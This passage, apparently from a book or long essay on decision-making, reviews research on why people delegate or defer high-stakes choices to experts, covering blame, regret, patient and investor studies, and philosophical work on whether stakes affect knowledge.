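Suppose, as before, that the surgeon is right 85 per cent of the time and she is right 70 per cent of the time, with £1,000 at stake. Suppose also that she would pay £400 to avoid being at fault for a bad outcome. If she decides alone, she is at fault 30 per cent of the time, which costs her £120 on average. If she hands over the decision and the surgeon takes all the blame, she saves that £120 and gains £150 from his greater accuracy. She would do better to delegate even to a surgeon who was right only 60 per cent of the time,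 because she would save £120 and lose only £100 from his lower accuracy.

Even if she would get the full blame whoever decided, she should still delegate to the better surgeon, because she would be blamed 15 per cent of the time instead of 30. Being unable to pass on the blame removes her reason to delegate to a worse judge, but it gives her no reason to overrule a better one. She would have a reason to do that only if people blamed her more for handing over the decision than for getting it wrong herself. With these figures, they would have to blame her more than four and a half times as much.

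### Regret over difficult choices

Psychologists distinguish regret from disappointment. A patient is disappointed if her operation turns out worse than she had hoped, whoever chose it. She feels regret if she thinks she was responsible for the bad result. Letting the surgeon decide can spare her some of that regret.

In *Delegating Decisions*, Steffel and Williams report eight experiments on whether people delegate to avoid regret. They first checked that people expect delegating to help. In a pilot study, 196 people imagined disliking an ice cream that they had either chosen themselves or asked the server, Jenny, to choose. They expected delegating to shift some of the responsibility to Jenny but leave them with the larger part. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their own responsibility at 5.9 if they had chosen and 4.5 if Jenny had, and hers at 1.7 and 3.3 respectively.

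If people delegate to avoid regret, we would expect them to do so more when a choice is difficult, because they are then more likely to wish they had picked the other option. In one experiment, students could choose a free pair of earphones or let the experimenter choose. They let him choose 28 per cent of the time when the two pairs were nearly alike, and 11 per cent when the pairs were very different. Other students imagined having a neck injury that could be treated with surgery, which might leave them with constant pain, or with drugs, which left them at risk of paralysis. Twenty per cent asked the doctor to decide when he described these options in plain language, compared with 38 per cent when he used medical jargon.

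The jargon did not make the doctor more skilful or the surgery safer. Students who read it remembered fewer details, but the gap was just as wide among those who remembered everything. A patient may leave the decision to her surgeon because he has earned her trust or because he explained the operation badly.

Steffel and Williams conclude that people delegate difficult decisions whether or not the decisions are important. If so, higher stakes don't change how reluctant people are to hand over a decision. But only one of the experiments varied importance. The 815 participants imagined choosing a new doctor and could ask their current doctor to choose instead. Some would be bound by the choice for a year, with a fee for leaving early, while others could switch whenever they liked. About 35 per cent delegated the binding choice and about 38 per cent the non-binding one, a difference that could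 easily be due to chance. However, participants rated the binding choice only slightly more important, at 4.9 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people would delegate differently when the gap in importance is larger, as between choosing a doctor and choosing whether to have an operation.

Participants who had to choose between two foreign films preferred to delegate to an expert. If a friend had seen both films, 68 per cent let the friend decide, but only 42 per cent did if the friend had seen neither. Difficulty raised delegation by about the same amount in both cases, so the claim that people delegate regardless of expertise applies only to this increase. People in a separate test rated the relevant expertise of a friend who had seen neither film at 3.75 out of 7, perhaps because a friend can know your taste without knowing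 the film.

To separate regret from disappointment as reasons for delegating, Steffel and Williams had 823 people rank 14 ice cream flavours, then offered each person two of them. The two were close together or far apart in the person's ranking, and near its top or bottom. People who delegate to avoid disappointment should do so most when both flavours are unappealing, because they will probably dislike either one, while those avoiding regret should do so most when the flavours are closely ranked, because it is then easy to pick the wrong one. On a seven-point scale, the wish to delegate averaged 3.8 for closely ranked flavours and 3.4 for distant ones, and was about the same for appealing and unappealing flavours.

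Participants then imagined being unhappy with a flavour they had chosen. Four questions measured regret (for example, whether they would want to kick themselves) and four measured disappointment (for example, whether they would feel powerless to get a good flavour). Anticipated regret predicted delegation directly, while anticipated disappointment predicted it only through regret, as one would expect if people must be disappointed before they can feel regret.

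This is fairly good evidence that disappointment is not the main motive, but weaker evidence that regret is. Participants answered the questions about their feelings after saying whether they wanted to delegate, so they may have been explaining a choice they had already made. Regret also accounted for only a small part of the link between finding the choice hard and wanting Jenny's help. Most of that link involved neither emotion, so perhaps people simply dislike making hard choices.

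A person who can't delegate a hard choice may avoid making it. In another experiment, students could buy a tea or leave without one. With 30 teas on offer, 37 per cent bought one when they had to choose for themselves, but 86 per cent did when they could let a salesperson choose. With six teas, being able to delegate made no difference. If patients behave like this, a woman who doesn't want to choose between surgery and physiotherapy may avoid either obeying or overruling her surgeon by not making another appointment.

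### Deciding for other people

Many serious decisions affect someone other than the person making them. Steffel, Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham studied such decisions in experiments published in 2016. According to Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, participants were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when it was for someone else as when it was for themselves. In one experiment, participants imagined booking a hotel for a business trip and could leave the choice to an office manager. They delegated more often when the room was for their boss, especially if the only hotels available had two stars.

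People booking for their boss may have feared the boss's anger, so the researchers told some of them that the boss would never find out who had chosen. These participants delegated less than those whose boss would know, but still more than people booking for themselves. Fear of the boss's blame therefore explains some of the delegation, and the rest seems to come from not wanting to feel responsible for another person's bad stay.

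Steffel reports in *With great power, comes great responsibility* that participants wanted to delegate to someone who could take responsibility from them. They were no more inclined to put off a choice or toss a coin when choosing for others than for themselves, perhaps because a coin can't be at fault. They delegated less if they would remain officially responsible for the result. They also avoided delegating to subordinates, even when the subordinate would be officially responsible, because they expected to be blamed anyway. Overall, they preferred to delegate to a co-worker with relevant expertise, but when all the options were unappealing, they would delegate to anyone who could take the blame.

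Steffel thinks this helps explain why managers keep decisions that their employees could make more efficiently. If so, the managers are making a mistake even by selfish standards. A manager who will be blamed regardless of who decides should want the decision made by the person most likely to get it right, who may be a subordinate. It makes sense for her to keep the decision only if she is the better judge, or if delegating would itself get her into trouble.

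People who decide for others may also become less sure of their own judgement. Bao, Edelson and Hare tested this in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (2026), using a task that has a right answer and involves no gambling. Participants looked at two circles and said which contained more dots. A right answer earned 15 points, either for the participant alone or for each of the four people in the participant's group, depending on the round. After each answer, participants rated their confidence, and they were paid in a way that rewarded honest ratings. Around 400 volunteers took part across several experiments, according to the Zurich Center for Neuroeconomics' *Deciding for others makes us less confident*.

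Participants were just as accurate when they answered for the group, but less confident. Making the circles harder to tell apart lowered their confidence much more. In one version, 108 people learned after every answer whether they had been right, and saw a summary of their results every ten rounds. Their confidence then matched their accuracy when they answered for themselves, but they still underrated themselves when they answered for the group. People who felt closer to their group tended to lose more confidence, though the link was weak. This suggests that a daughter deciding about her father's operation may doubt herself more than she would if the patient were a stranger.

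In another version, participants could leave the answer to a panel of experts, and they knew whether the panel was right 70 or 90 per cent of the time. Bao and colleagues reasoned that people would delegate when their confidence in their own answer fell below the experts' accuracy. Suppose a participant is 92 per cent sure of an answer when only her own money depends on it and 89 per cent sure when the group's does. She should delegate to the 90 per cent experts only when the group's money is at stake, and never to the 70 per cent experts.

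Participants delegated more to the 90 per cent experts when deciding for the group, but no more to the 70 per cent ones. A simulation reproduced the increase from the loss of confidence alone. The researchers had measured that loss in a separate task in which nobody could delegate, so other causes may have contributed. Most participants also kept more decisions than their confidence justified, which fits the control premium. Because wanting control makes people delegate too little and underrating themselves makes them delegate too much, responsibility for others could make someone's choices about delegating better or worse.

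When a participant answers for a group of four, four times as much money is at stake. To test whether the money alone mattered, Bao and colleagues had other people answer only for themselves, for either 15 or 60 points. Larger payments made them slower but no less confident, so paying one person four times as much has a different effect from making three other people depend on her answer. These participants couldn't delegate, however, so the experiment doesn't directly show whether more money would have made them more willing to rely on an expert.

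Most laboratory studies of stakes vary only the money, so they may miss part of what makes a decision feel serious. A patient's decision also affects her family, and a minister's affects people he will never meet. The experiments on responsibility suggest that it makes people more willing to rely on someone else, whereas the popular belief is that higher stakes make them less willing. This also applies to the surgeon, who is deciding for another person and so may be quicker to ask a colleague about his patient's back than about his own.

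### Where the blame goes

People who delegate to escape blame assume that others will let them. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this assumption in *Shifting the Blame* with a four-player game. The first player could divide 20 points equally, with 5 for everyone, or unequally, with 9 each for himself and the second player and 1 each for the other two. He could also leave the decision to the second player, who stood to gain just as much from the unequal division. One of the remaining two players could then pay a point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

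When the second player chose the unequal division, the losers punished mainly him and hardly punished the player who had delegated the choice to him. The first players seem to have expected this, because they delegated three times as often when the losers could punish as when they couldn't. Delegating was also their most profitable option. In a version with ten rounds, the losers kept punishing in the same way and the first players delegated more and more often.

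Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern by how much each player's action raised the chance of the unequal division. About 40 per cent of the second players chose it when they could. Handing one of them the decision therefore created a substantial chance of an unfair result, but the result became certain only when that player chose it. This measure predicted punishment better than theories based on how unequal the result was or whether a player had meant to be unkind.

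The first player could pass less of the blame to a die than to a second player, even though the die produced the unequal division exactly as often as the second players did. He also avoided slightly less blame when delegating was his only way to be selfish, perhaps because the losers could more easily guess why he had delegated.

An intermediary can attract blame even without any real power. Oexl and Grossman (2013) found that people who made a selfish choice through an intermediary were punished less than those who made it directly, although the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. But using an intermediary can also backfire. *Shifting blame*, by Garofalo and Rott, describes an experiment in which some decision-makers had a spokesperson announce an unfair division for them. Recipients punished both the decision-makers and the spokespeople more often and more heavily,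 apparently because of how the spokespeople delivered the news.

These players were trying to escape blame for greed, whereas a patient who defers to her surgeon is at most trying to escape blame for a mistake. The second player also had no expertise to justify giving him the decision. Observers may well be more forgiving of someone who consulted a specialist, but the games don't test that.

### Paying not to choose

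If delegating protects people from blame, some should be willing to pay to delegate even when the other person can't choose any better. Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026) tested this in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* with about 800 online investors in the UK. In the easiest task, investors chose between two lotteries on a coin toss. One paid more on heads and the other paid the same amounts in reverse, so neither was better. Investors could pay a fee of 10 pence or £1 to use the choice made by one of five earlier participants.

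Investors delegated this trivial choice about half the time. When the fee was 10 pence and they couldn't see what earlier participants had earned, 54 per cent delegated it, compared with 71 per cent for the complicated task of building a portfolio. In that condition, raising the fee to £1 cut delegation by about 17 percentage points. Saving effort wasn't their only reason for delegating, because 200 of the investors had to make their own choice before deciding whether to replace it, and they delegated almost as often.

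Freer and colleagues attribute the trivial delegation to "blame shifting", but they use the term for any reluctance to decide that is unrelated to getting a better result. No onlooker could blame these investors, and the earlier participants would never know that anyone had copied them. If the investors were avoiding blame, it must have been self-blame. Some may have assumed that a feature with a price must be worth something. About a third of the investors had answered every comprehension question correctly at the first attempt, and they delegated at similar rates. Confusion is therefore unlikely to explain most of the trivial delegation.

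The result is hard to reconcile with the experiments on control. Meemann's participants offered money about half the time to choose between equally good lotteries, while these investors paid about half the time to avoid such a choice. Both results may have arisen partly because people use whatever option the experimenter offers them. Freer and colleagues suggest that the designs differ in too many ways to say what caused the contrast, and that some people may like deciding while others dislike it. A small payment in one of these experiments is therefore weak evidence that people in general want control or want to avoid it.

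### When a professional overrules an expert

Professionals who act on expert advice often have to answer for the result to other people. Consider a pension trustee whose investment adviser tells her to sell a fund that she would prefer to keep. If they are as accurate as the surgeon and his patient, he will be right in about 71 per cent of their disagreements. Let F be the blame she gets for following him when he is wrong, and O the blame for overruling him when he is right. If she cares only about avoiding blame, she should follow him when the probability that he is right is above

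F / (F + O).

This has the same form as the trust threshold, with blame in place of losses. If people would blame her four times as much for overruling good advice as for following bad advice, she should follow him even if he is right in only a quarter of their disagreements. If they would blame her three times as much for following bad advice as for overruling good advice, she should follow him only if he is right in more than three-quarters of them. He is right in 71 per cent, so in that case she should overrule him.

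Following an expert protects people from blame most when others accept that the decision was the expert's to make. Some firms advertise this protection. Bartling and Fischbacher quote one that supplies temporary executives to businesses in trouble and says the permanent leaders can take over "untainted" by resentment of unpopular decisions. Management consultants only give advice, but that advice can also shield executives from blame. Overruling an expert is risky if the advice was in writing, because everyone can later see that the decision-maker was warned.

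Following an adviser protects a trustee less from blame if she is officially responsible whatever he says, as a doctor may be when she uses an AI system. It also protects her less if the adviser works for her. Steffel gives the example of John Stumpf, who resigned as head of Wells Fargo after public anger that he had not known about his staff's fraudulent sales practices or done more to stop them. A trustee could expect similar treatment if she followed her adviser's recommendations without asking questions, knowing that he earned a commission on every sale.

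Raising the stakes changes whether the trustee should follow her adviser only if it changes the blame for ignoring him more than the blame for following him, or the reverse. A large loss may lead to an inquiry where a small one would lead to a few complaints. As the fund grows, she will defer to him more if she expects the inquiry to ask why she ignored him, and less if she expects it to ask why she signed whatever he put in front of her. The pensioners would want her to follow him in both cases, as long as his mistakes would cost them no more than hers.

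## What patients and investors do

Few of the experiments described so far put more than a small sum of anyone's own money at risk. Patients and investors make decisions that matter far more to them, and researchers have asked them who should decide or recorded what they did when an adviser offered help. The weakness of this evidence is that researchers cannot assign cancer or wealth at random, so people with a lot at stake also differ in other ways from people with little.

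### Imagining cancer and having it

Degner and Sloan (1992) surveyed 436 people who had recently learned that they had cancer and 482 members of the public, who had to imagine having it. Both groups sorted cards describing five ways of choosing a treatment, from deciding alone to leaving the choice to the doctor. Among the public, 64 per cent thought they would want to choose their own treatment, but 59 per cent of the patients wanted the doctor to choose.

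Most of the healthy people surveyed wanted to keep control of a grave decision, but most of the cancer patients preferred to leave it to the doctor. The higher stakes may not be the reason. The patients had met the doctor they would be relying on, and some of them must have felt ill or exhausted. If the two groups differed in age, that would matter too, since older people more often want the doctor to decide. The survey also can't show that cancer changed anyone's mind, because nobody had questioned the patients before their diagnosis.

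*A role for the sick role* (1997) made a closer comparison by questioning patients and the people accompanying them. Among the cancer patients, 62 per cent said the doctor should make treatment decisions in general, with or without considering the patient's opinion, compared with 46 per cent of their companions. Among people who had undergone surgery, 52 per cent chose the doctor, compared with 36 per cent of their companions. Only 165 people took part, so the gap between patients and companions could just about be due to chance, and the smaller gap between the two groups of patients could easily be.

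One questionnaire asks the same person about illnesses of different severity: a respiratory infection, high blood pressure and a heart attack. Patients wanted their doctors to make the main decisions, and most wanted less say as the illness became more serious. *Preferences for autonomy when patients are physicians* compared ordinary patients with doctors who answered as patients. The doctors wanted slightly more say, but severity reduced their wish to decide by about as much as it did for ordinary patients. A lack of medical knowledge is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people want to hand over decisions about serious illness.

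A heart attack is also more urgent than a cough and leaves less time to compare treatments, and most of these people weren't having one when they answered. Arora and McHorney criticise earlier research for relying on hypothetical illness. They studied about 2,200 people with chronic conditions, 69 per cent of whom preferred to leave medical decisions to their doctors. People with severe diabetes were less likely to want an active role than people with mild high blood pressure, which fits the idea that sicker patients defer more. But so were people with mild heart disease, so the kind of disease may matter as much as its severity.

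*Patients' preferences for participation in clinical decision making*, a review of published surveys, reports that patients with more serious conditions more often prefer a passive role. But personal characteristics and circumstances together explain 20 per cent or less of the variation in patients' preferences, so a surgeon who knows a patient's age, education and diagnosis still has to ask what role the patient wants.

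### Which part of the decision

Researchers may have misread some of these answers by treating a medical decision as a single task. Kraetschmer, Irvine and Deber (1996), in *What Role Do Patients Wish to Play in Treatment Decision Making?*, divide it into problem solving (finding the one right answer) and decision making (choosing the outcomes one most wants). For the woman with back pain, problem solving means finding out whether her vertebrae are causing the pain, and decision making means judging whether relief would be worth months of recovery and the risk of a complication.

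In a survey of 300 patients having an angiogram (an X-ray of the blood vessels) at a Toronto hospital, nearly all wanted the doctor to solve the medical problem or help solve it, but most also wanted to take part in choosing between outcomes. A patient who tells a researcher that "the doctor should decide" may be thinking only of solving the problem. This could account for some of the effect of severity, if people think of a heart attack as mostly a problem to solve.

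For *How does trust affect patient preferences for participation in decision-making?*, Kraetschmer, Sharpe and colleagues (2004) surveyed 606 patients in breast cancer, prostate cancer and fracture clinics. The patients answered once about their own condition and once about imaginary chest pain. Hardly anyone wanted to decide alone in either case. About 30 per cent wanted to leave everything to the doctor for their own condition, compared with about half for the chest pain.

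Many of these patients had cancer, which is at least as grave as chest pain, yet they wanted more say over the disease they had than over the chest pain they imagined. That doesn't fit the idea that real illness makes people hand over decisions. Perhaps they thought of chest pain as an emergency, or had learned enough about their own condition to have views on it. The patients who wanted to decide alone tended to trust their doctors less, though a survey like this can't show whether distrust makes people want control or the reverse.

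Like the people with Parkinson's disease, the patients who answered the questionnaire about infections and heart attacks very much wanted to be informed. How much patients wanted to know was almost unrelated to how much they wanted to make the decisions (correlation 0.09).

### How preferences have changed

Patients now seem to want more say than they did when Degner and Sloan carried out their survey. In a set of 115 studies of patients' preferences, most respondents wanted to share decisions in 50 per cent of the studies from before 2000 and 71 per cent of the later ones. Among 3,491 people with cancer in six North American studies, 26 per cent wanted to make the decision themselves, 49 per cent wanted to share it, and 25 per cent wanted to leave it to the doctor, compared with 59 per cent in Degner and Sloan's survey.

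Part of this change may be due to differences between the questionnaires. Patients also have more treatments to choose between than they used to. But cancer remained a serious diagnosis throughout those years, so a fall this large suggests that what people expect of doctors affects their willingness to defer at least as much as the stakes do.

Patients don't always get the role they want. In the six cancer studies, about six in ten had the role they preferred, and 36 per cent said the doctor had made the decision. Some patients may enjoy a larger role than they wanted. According to *Most cancer patients prefer shared decision making*, a trade report on research by Kehl and colleagues, patients who had shared the decision were more satisfied with how their doctors communicated, even if they would have preferred the doctor to be in control. Two commentators weren't surprised, since the satisfaction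 questions covered things likely to be missing when a doctor decides alone. They were more impressed that these patients also rated the quality of their care more highly. But patients who are pleased with their care may be more likely to remember the decision as shared.

### Doctors who won't recommend

Some doctors respond to patients' demand for a larger role in decisions by describing the options and refusing to say which they would choose. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life*, by Samantha Kassirer, Emma Levine and Celia Gaertig, reports six experiments, with 3,867 participants, on how people react to this. In most of them, participants imagined a hard choice between two treatments, neither objectively better. The doctor explained both, then either recommended one or said the choice was up to the participant.

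In the first experiment, 196 people rated the doctor on seven-point scales. Those who received a recommendation rated him 4.6 for helpfulness and 5.1 for competence, compared with 4.0 and 4.7 among those who didn't. They rated him no less ethical. People also preferred a recommendation even when they hadn't asked for one, and even when the doctor who left the choice to them had first described similar cases. Results were similar for retirement-plan advisers. When participants compared two doctors side by side, 67.5 per cent said they would go to the one who recommended a treatment.

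Doctors don't seem to expect this. The researchers described a similar consultation to 127 physicians, who split about evenly over whether patients would think better of a doctor who recommended a treatment or one who didn't. Johnston and Pfeifer (1998), in *Patient and Physician Roles in End-of-Life Decision Making*, found a similar mismatch among 329 outpatients and 272 physicians. Patients were more likely than physicians to think that a doctor should give a recommendation as well as the facts, and less likely to think that the patient alone was responsible for the decision.

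Kassirer and colleagues call a recommendation "paternalism", but the patients in their experiments were free to ignore it. The experiments therefore show that people value advice, but provide little evidence on whether they would defer or delegate. Nearly a third of the participants who compared the two doctors preferred the one who left the choice to them.

The experiments didn't vary the stakes either. The last one, with 805 people, replaced the imagined illness with a choice between two real raffles, in which participants could win money or prizes or lose money. They could pay their adviser up to ten cents. On average, recommending a raffle didn't change how much advisers were paid or how they were rated. Only people who found the choice difficult thought better of an adviser who recommended a raffle, and some who found it easy preferred not to get a recommendation.

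### Parents in France and the United States

The highest-stakes decision in this research is whether to withdraw a baby's life support. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) analysed 19 interviews with parents whose babies had died after treatment was limited or withdrawn. Nine were with American parents, who had made the decision themselves, and ten were with French parents, whose doctors had made it.

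The American parents often spoke of guilt. One mother said she felt she had "played a part in an execution". None of the French parents mentioned guilt, and one said she had never blamed herself. Still, most of the Americans seemed glad to have taken part in decisions about treatment, though they wished they hadn't had to make this one. One French mother said she preferred the doctors to decide, but that they shouldn't be the only ones with a say.

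The American and French parents differed in other ways besides who decided. The Americans' medical teams changed often, while the French parents got less information from their doctors and seemed to trust them more. American doctors also tended to offer to withdraw treatment only when a baby was very likely to die anyway, so the parents had less control than they felt. To isolate the effect of choosing, Botti and colleagues ran three experiments in which American students imagined being the parents of a baby called Julie, who had a brain haemorrhage.

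The first study had 177 students. Some had to choose whether to continue the treatment, and 71 per cent of them chose to withdraw it. Others heard the doctors describe both options and say that the doctors had decided to withdraw it. The students who chose withdrawal rated their negative feelings at 7.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.6 for those whose doctors chose it. A third group heard that the doctors would withdraw treatment but not what would happen if it continued. These students rated their negative feelings at 7.5, about the same as those who chose withdrawal themselves, so doctors who conceal the alternative to protect parents may not help them.

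The students who chose rated how much they liked making the decision at an average of 1.6 out of 9. But when asked how much they would rather have left it to the doctors, they answered only 2.7. The students whose doctors had explained and decided were more willing to change places, at 4.8. Botti and colleagues suggest that people feel morally obliged to make such a decision even while they want to escape it. This limits what we can infer from the experiments on anticipated regret, because a person can expect to suffer for making a decision and still refuse to hand it over.

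A second experiment, with 146 students, produced the same pattern when the doctors chose to continue the treatment, whether or not the student agreed with them. In the third, with 145 students, the doctors told some students that, in their opinion, withdrawing treatment was the only option. The students who then chose withdrawal felt no worse than those whose doctors had decided. Botti and colleagues conclude that the doctors' opinion made the choosers feel less like the cause of the death. But only about half of the change came from choosers feeling better (their average fell from 7.4 to 6.8). The rest came from the other students feeling worse, which that explanation doesn't predict.

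The students were randomly assigned, unlike the bereaved parents, but they had no baby to lose, so each kind of evidence covers a weakness of the other. Neither tests the effect of the stakes, because they were equally terrible for everyone. Both do show that people can want to keep a decision even when the stakes are highest and they take no pleasure in making it.

### Asking another doctor

A patient who wants neither to defer to her surgeon nor to rely on her own judgment can ask a second surgeon. A second opinion costs the same whether the operation is large or small, so it is most worthwhile when the stakes are high. Even patients with serious illnesses may not seek one often. Kurian and colleagues (2017) surveyed 1,901 American women with early breast cancer, and about 10 per cent had sought a second opinion from another medical oncologist. This low figure is hard to interpret because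 a woman may trust her first doctor, fear the delay, or lack the money or insurance for another appointment.

Payne and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies of second opinions that patients had arranged. Most of the opinions confirmed the first doctor's view, but 10 to 62 per cent, depending on the study, led to a major change in diagnosis, treatment or outlook. Meyer, Singh and Graber (2015) examined 6,791 second opinions from an American programme and found that 15 per cent changed the diagnosis and 37 per cent changed the treatment. Treatment may have changed more often because doctors who agree on a diagnosis can still weigh the possible outcomes differently.

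It would be a mistake to conclude that the first doctor is wrong about treatment 37 per cent of the time. People who seek a second opinion often have a puzzling illness or a reason to doubt the first one, and the second doctor may be the one who is mistaken. Suppose two surgeons are each right 85 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. When there are only two options, they will disagree in

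2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5 per cent

of cases, and each will be right in half of those. Two good surgeons should therefore disagree quite often, and without evidence of how patients fared afterwards, a changed recommendation doesn't show that the patient was right to doubt the first.

### Free advice for investors

Investors are easier to study in one respect, because their accounts record what they do. In *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?*, Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012) worked with a large German brokerage that offered advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen customers. The brokerage wrote to them and telephoned those who didn't reply. The advice was free, came from a computer program that improves the balance of a portfolio, and didn't push products with high commissions. About 5 per cent of the customers accepted it.

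Most of those who accepted didn't follow the recommendations at all. The same researchers report in *Good Financial Advice* (2011) that more than a third acted against them, by buying securities the program hadn't recommended or selling ones it had recommended keeping. The advice would have spread their risks better, for example by cutting the share of German stocks in their portfolios from 52 to 31 per cent. Customers would have had to replace three-quarters of their holdings on average, which may have seemed like too much trouble, although they had been replacing 70 per cent a year before anyone advised them.

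The customers were an unusual group, which weakens the evidence that people resist expert advice about their own money. They already managed their own investments through a brokerage, whereas a survey found that more than 80 per cent of German retail investors consult an adviser before investing. But people who consult an adviser may not rely on one. *Personal financial advice and portfolio quality* cites survey data in which only 27 per cent of investors relied on advisers "somewhat" or "a great deal", about as many as relied on friends, family and colleagues (25 per cent).

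Customers may also have been put off because the advice was free. They could reasonably wonder why a brokerage was giving it away, and experience elsewhere would have justified their suspicion. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, trained auditors posed as clients and showed advisers different portfolios. The advisers encouraged them to chase recent high returns and pushed funds with higher fees, even when the auditor's portfolio already held cheap index funds. The German advice was unbiased, but a customer reading an email had no easy way to know that. Hackethal and Inderst (2015) argue that regulators who try to eliminate exploitative advice address only part of the problem, since clients also ignore advice that would help them.

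### Whether wealthier investors delegate more

The customers who accepted advice were wealthier than those who didn't, the opposite of what we would expect if people became more reluctant to use advice as they had more to lose. They were also older, more experienced and more knowledgeable about finance, and more of them were men. Customers who had done worst in the past, and so had most to gain from help, were less likely to accept. Any of these differences could explain the link with wealth. A large portfolio also doesn't necessarily mean high stakes for its owner, since a rich person may hardly notice a loss that would ruin someone with modest savings.

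Wealthy people also have more reason to use advice with a fixed cost, however much they trust the adviser, because they have more money on which to earn a higher return. Suppose advice raises an investor's return by half a percentage point a year and costs her £500 a year, including the value of her time. She gains only if she has more than £100,000 invested. If the adviser instead charges 0.3 per cent of the portfolio a year and takes up none of her time, she gains whatever the size of her portfolio. A researcher who found that richer people use more advice would need to know how they pay for it before concluding that they are more willing to rely on an expert. The German advice was free, but it took as much time to read for a small portfolio as for a large one.

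More recently, Rossi and Utkus (2020), in *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, studied investors who had managed their own money and then joined a large American investment management service that combined an algorithm with human advisers. The service moved them from individual stocks into cheap index funds and improved their returns relative to risk, mainly by lowering the risk. The investors who gained most were also more likely to join and less likely to leave, the reverse of what happened at the German brokerage. But these investors had chosen to join and pay a fee, so they had probably thought harder about whether they needed help than people who receive an unexpected email.

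Vanguard, which sells advice, acknowledges the same difficulty in *The emotional and time value of advice*. It says that its advised clients differ from its other clients in wealth and age, and that wealthier clients may need advice more and be more likely to enrol. This fits the German result, but neither can show that having more money at risk makes a given person more willing to delegate.

Clients of these services can also take the decision back, and poor returns can make them less willing to leave it with someone else. Some human advisers keep more of their clients than others do, and in the American service those advisers' clients were less likely to quit when performance was poor. Whether an investor keeps delegating after losses may therefore depend partly on which adviser she has.

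## Whether high stakes justify refusing to defer

Records of what people do can't show whether the German investors were foolish to ignore free advice, or whether the American parents who were glad to have a say were right to want one. If only the frequency and harm of mistakes matter, a patient should follow a surgeon who is right more often than she is, however much is at stake, unless his mistakes do more harm than hers. Anyone who thinks high stakes justify refusing to defer therefore has to identify something else that matters. The most surprising suggestion is that a person can stop knowing something simply because more depends on it.

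### Knowing less when more depends on it

Bob and his wife are driving home on a Friday with money to deposit, but the queue at the bank is long. Bob suggests coming back on Saturday. His wife says many banks close on Saturdays, and Bob replies that he knows theirs will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one version, it hardly matters when they deposit the money. In the other, they have written a large cheque that will bounce unless the money reaches their account by Monday. Many philosophers judge that Bob knows the bank will be open in the first version but not in the second, although he has the same evidence in both.

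Keith DeRose introduced stories of this kind in 1992. He thinks the standard for applying the word "know" is higher when the people using it have more to lose. Jason Stanley, in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), argues instead that whether someone knows something depends on how much that person has at stake. On either view, an expert's word could be enough for knowledge when the stakes are low but not when they are high.

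Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath offer an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to Bob. In *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (2002), they argue that someone is justified in believing a claim only if it is rational for her to have the preferences she would have assuming the claim is true. They also propose a related principle for knowledge, that if she knows the claim, then what is best for her to do assuming it is true is also what is in fact best for her to do.

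Suppose a baker tells two customers that a cake contains no nuts, and that bakers who say this are right 99 times in 100. Each customer would get 1 unit of pleasure from a cake without nuts. A cake with nuts would cost the first customer, who merely dislikes them, 5 units, and would cost the second, who has a dangerous allergy, 1,000. On average, eating the cake is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.94 to the first customer, and

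0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01 to the second.

The argument runs as follows. If the second customer knows that the cake contains no nuts, she should do whatever would be best if it contained none, which is to eat it. But she shouldn't eat it, so she doesn't know that it contains no nuts, even though the first customer, who heard the same words from the same baker, may well know.

Critics mostly attack the first step. Jessica Brown, in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning* (2008), describes a surgeon who saw a patient in the morning and decided to remove the left kidney. In the operating theatre, she stops to look at the patient's notes. A student wonders whether she knows which kidney to remove. A nurse answers that of course she knows, but that she shouldn't operate without checking, given what would happen if she removed the wrong one. If the nurse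 is right, a person can know something and still have too much at stake to act on it unchecked. This fits what Hawthorne and Stanley's *Knowledge and Action* (2008) describes as a standard picture, on which the rational thing to do depends on a person's confidence and how good or bad the outcomes would be, not on what she knows.

Both sides of this unsettled philosophical dispute agree that the allergic customer should leave the cake alone. Her trust threshold is 99.9 per cent, and the baker reaches only 99 per cent. But neither side says she should prefer her own opinion of the cake to the baker's.

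The principle also affects patients less than one might expect. Suppose a surgeon who is right 99 per cent of the time recommends an operation, the only alternative is to wait, and either mistake would be equally bad. Operating is the best choice if we assume he is right, and it is still the best choice when we allow for the 1 per cent chance that he is wrong. This would remain true if a hundred times as much were at stake. So under this principle, raising the stakes gives no reason to deny that the patient knows she needs the operation.

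The answer changes if she can pay £300 for a second opinion that would halve the risk of error, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If the first surgeon is right, the second opinion is a waste of money. Given the risk that he is wrong, it is worth buying once the stakes exceed £60,000. Above that figure, her best choice is different from the one that would be best if he were right, so Fantl and McGrath would have to say that she doesn't know he is right. She then has a reason to see another surgeon, but not to go by her own view of her back, which has to pass the same test and rests on weaker evidence.

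Whether she knows therefore depends on what else she could do, as well as on how bad a mistake would be. The usual discussions of high stakes tend not to distinguish such factors. Baumann (2024), in *What's A(t) Stake?*, finds it remarkable that philosophers in this debate have hardly examined what stakes are, and argues that there is more than one kind.

### What ordinary speakers say

DeRose has written that the best grounds for his view come from how people use the word "know" outside philosophy. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, Rose, Machery and colleagues (2019) presented the bank stories to 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries. Each person read one version. The researchers excluded those who answered incorrectly when asked whether the deposit was important. Of the remaining 3,530, 85 per cent said that Bob's claim to know was true when little depended on it, and 82 per cent when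 a lot did.

Some participants might have been answering from Bob's point of view, so the researchers also asked whether he knew or only thought he knew. Fewer people then said he knew, but the stakes still made little difference (63 per cent against 58). On the first question, the stakes made a clear but small difference only in Spain, the UK and Japan.

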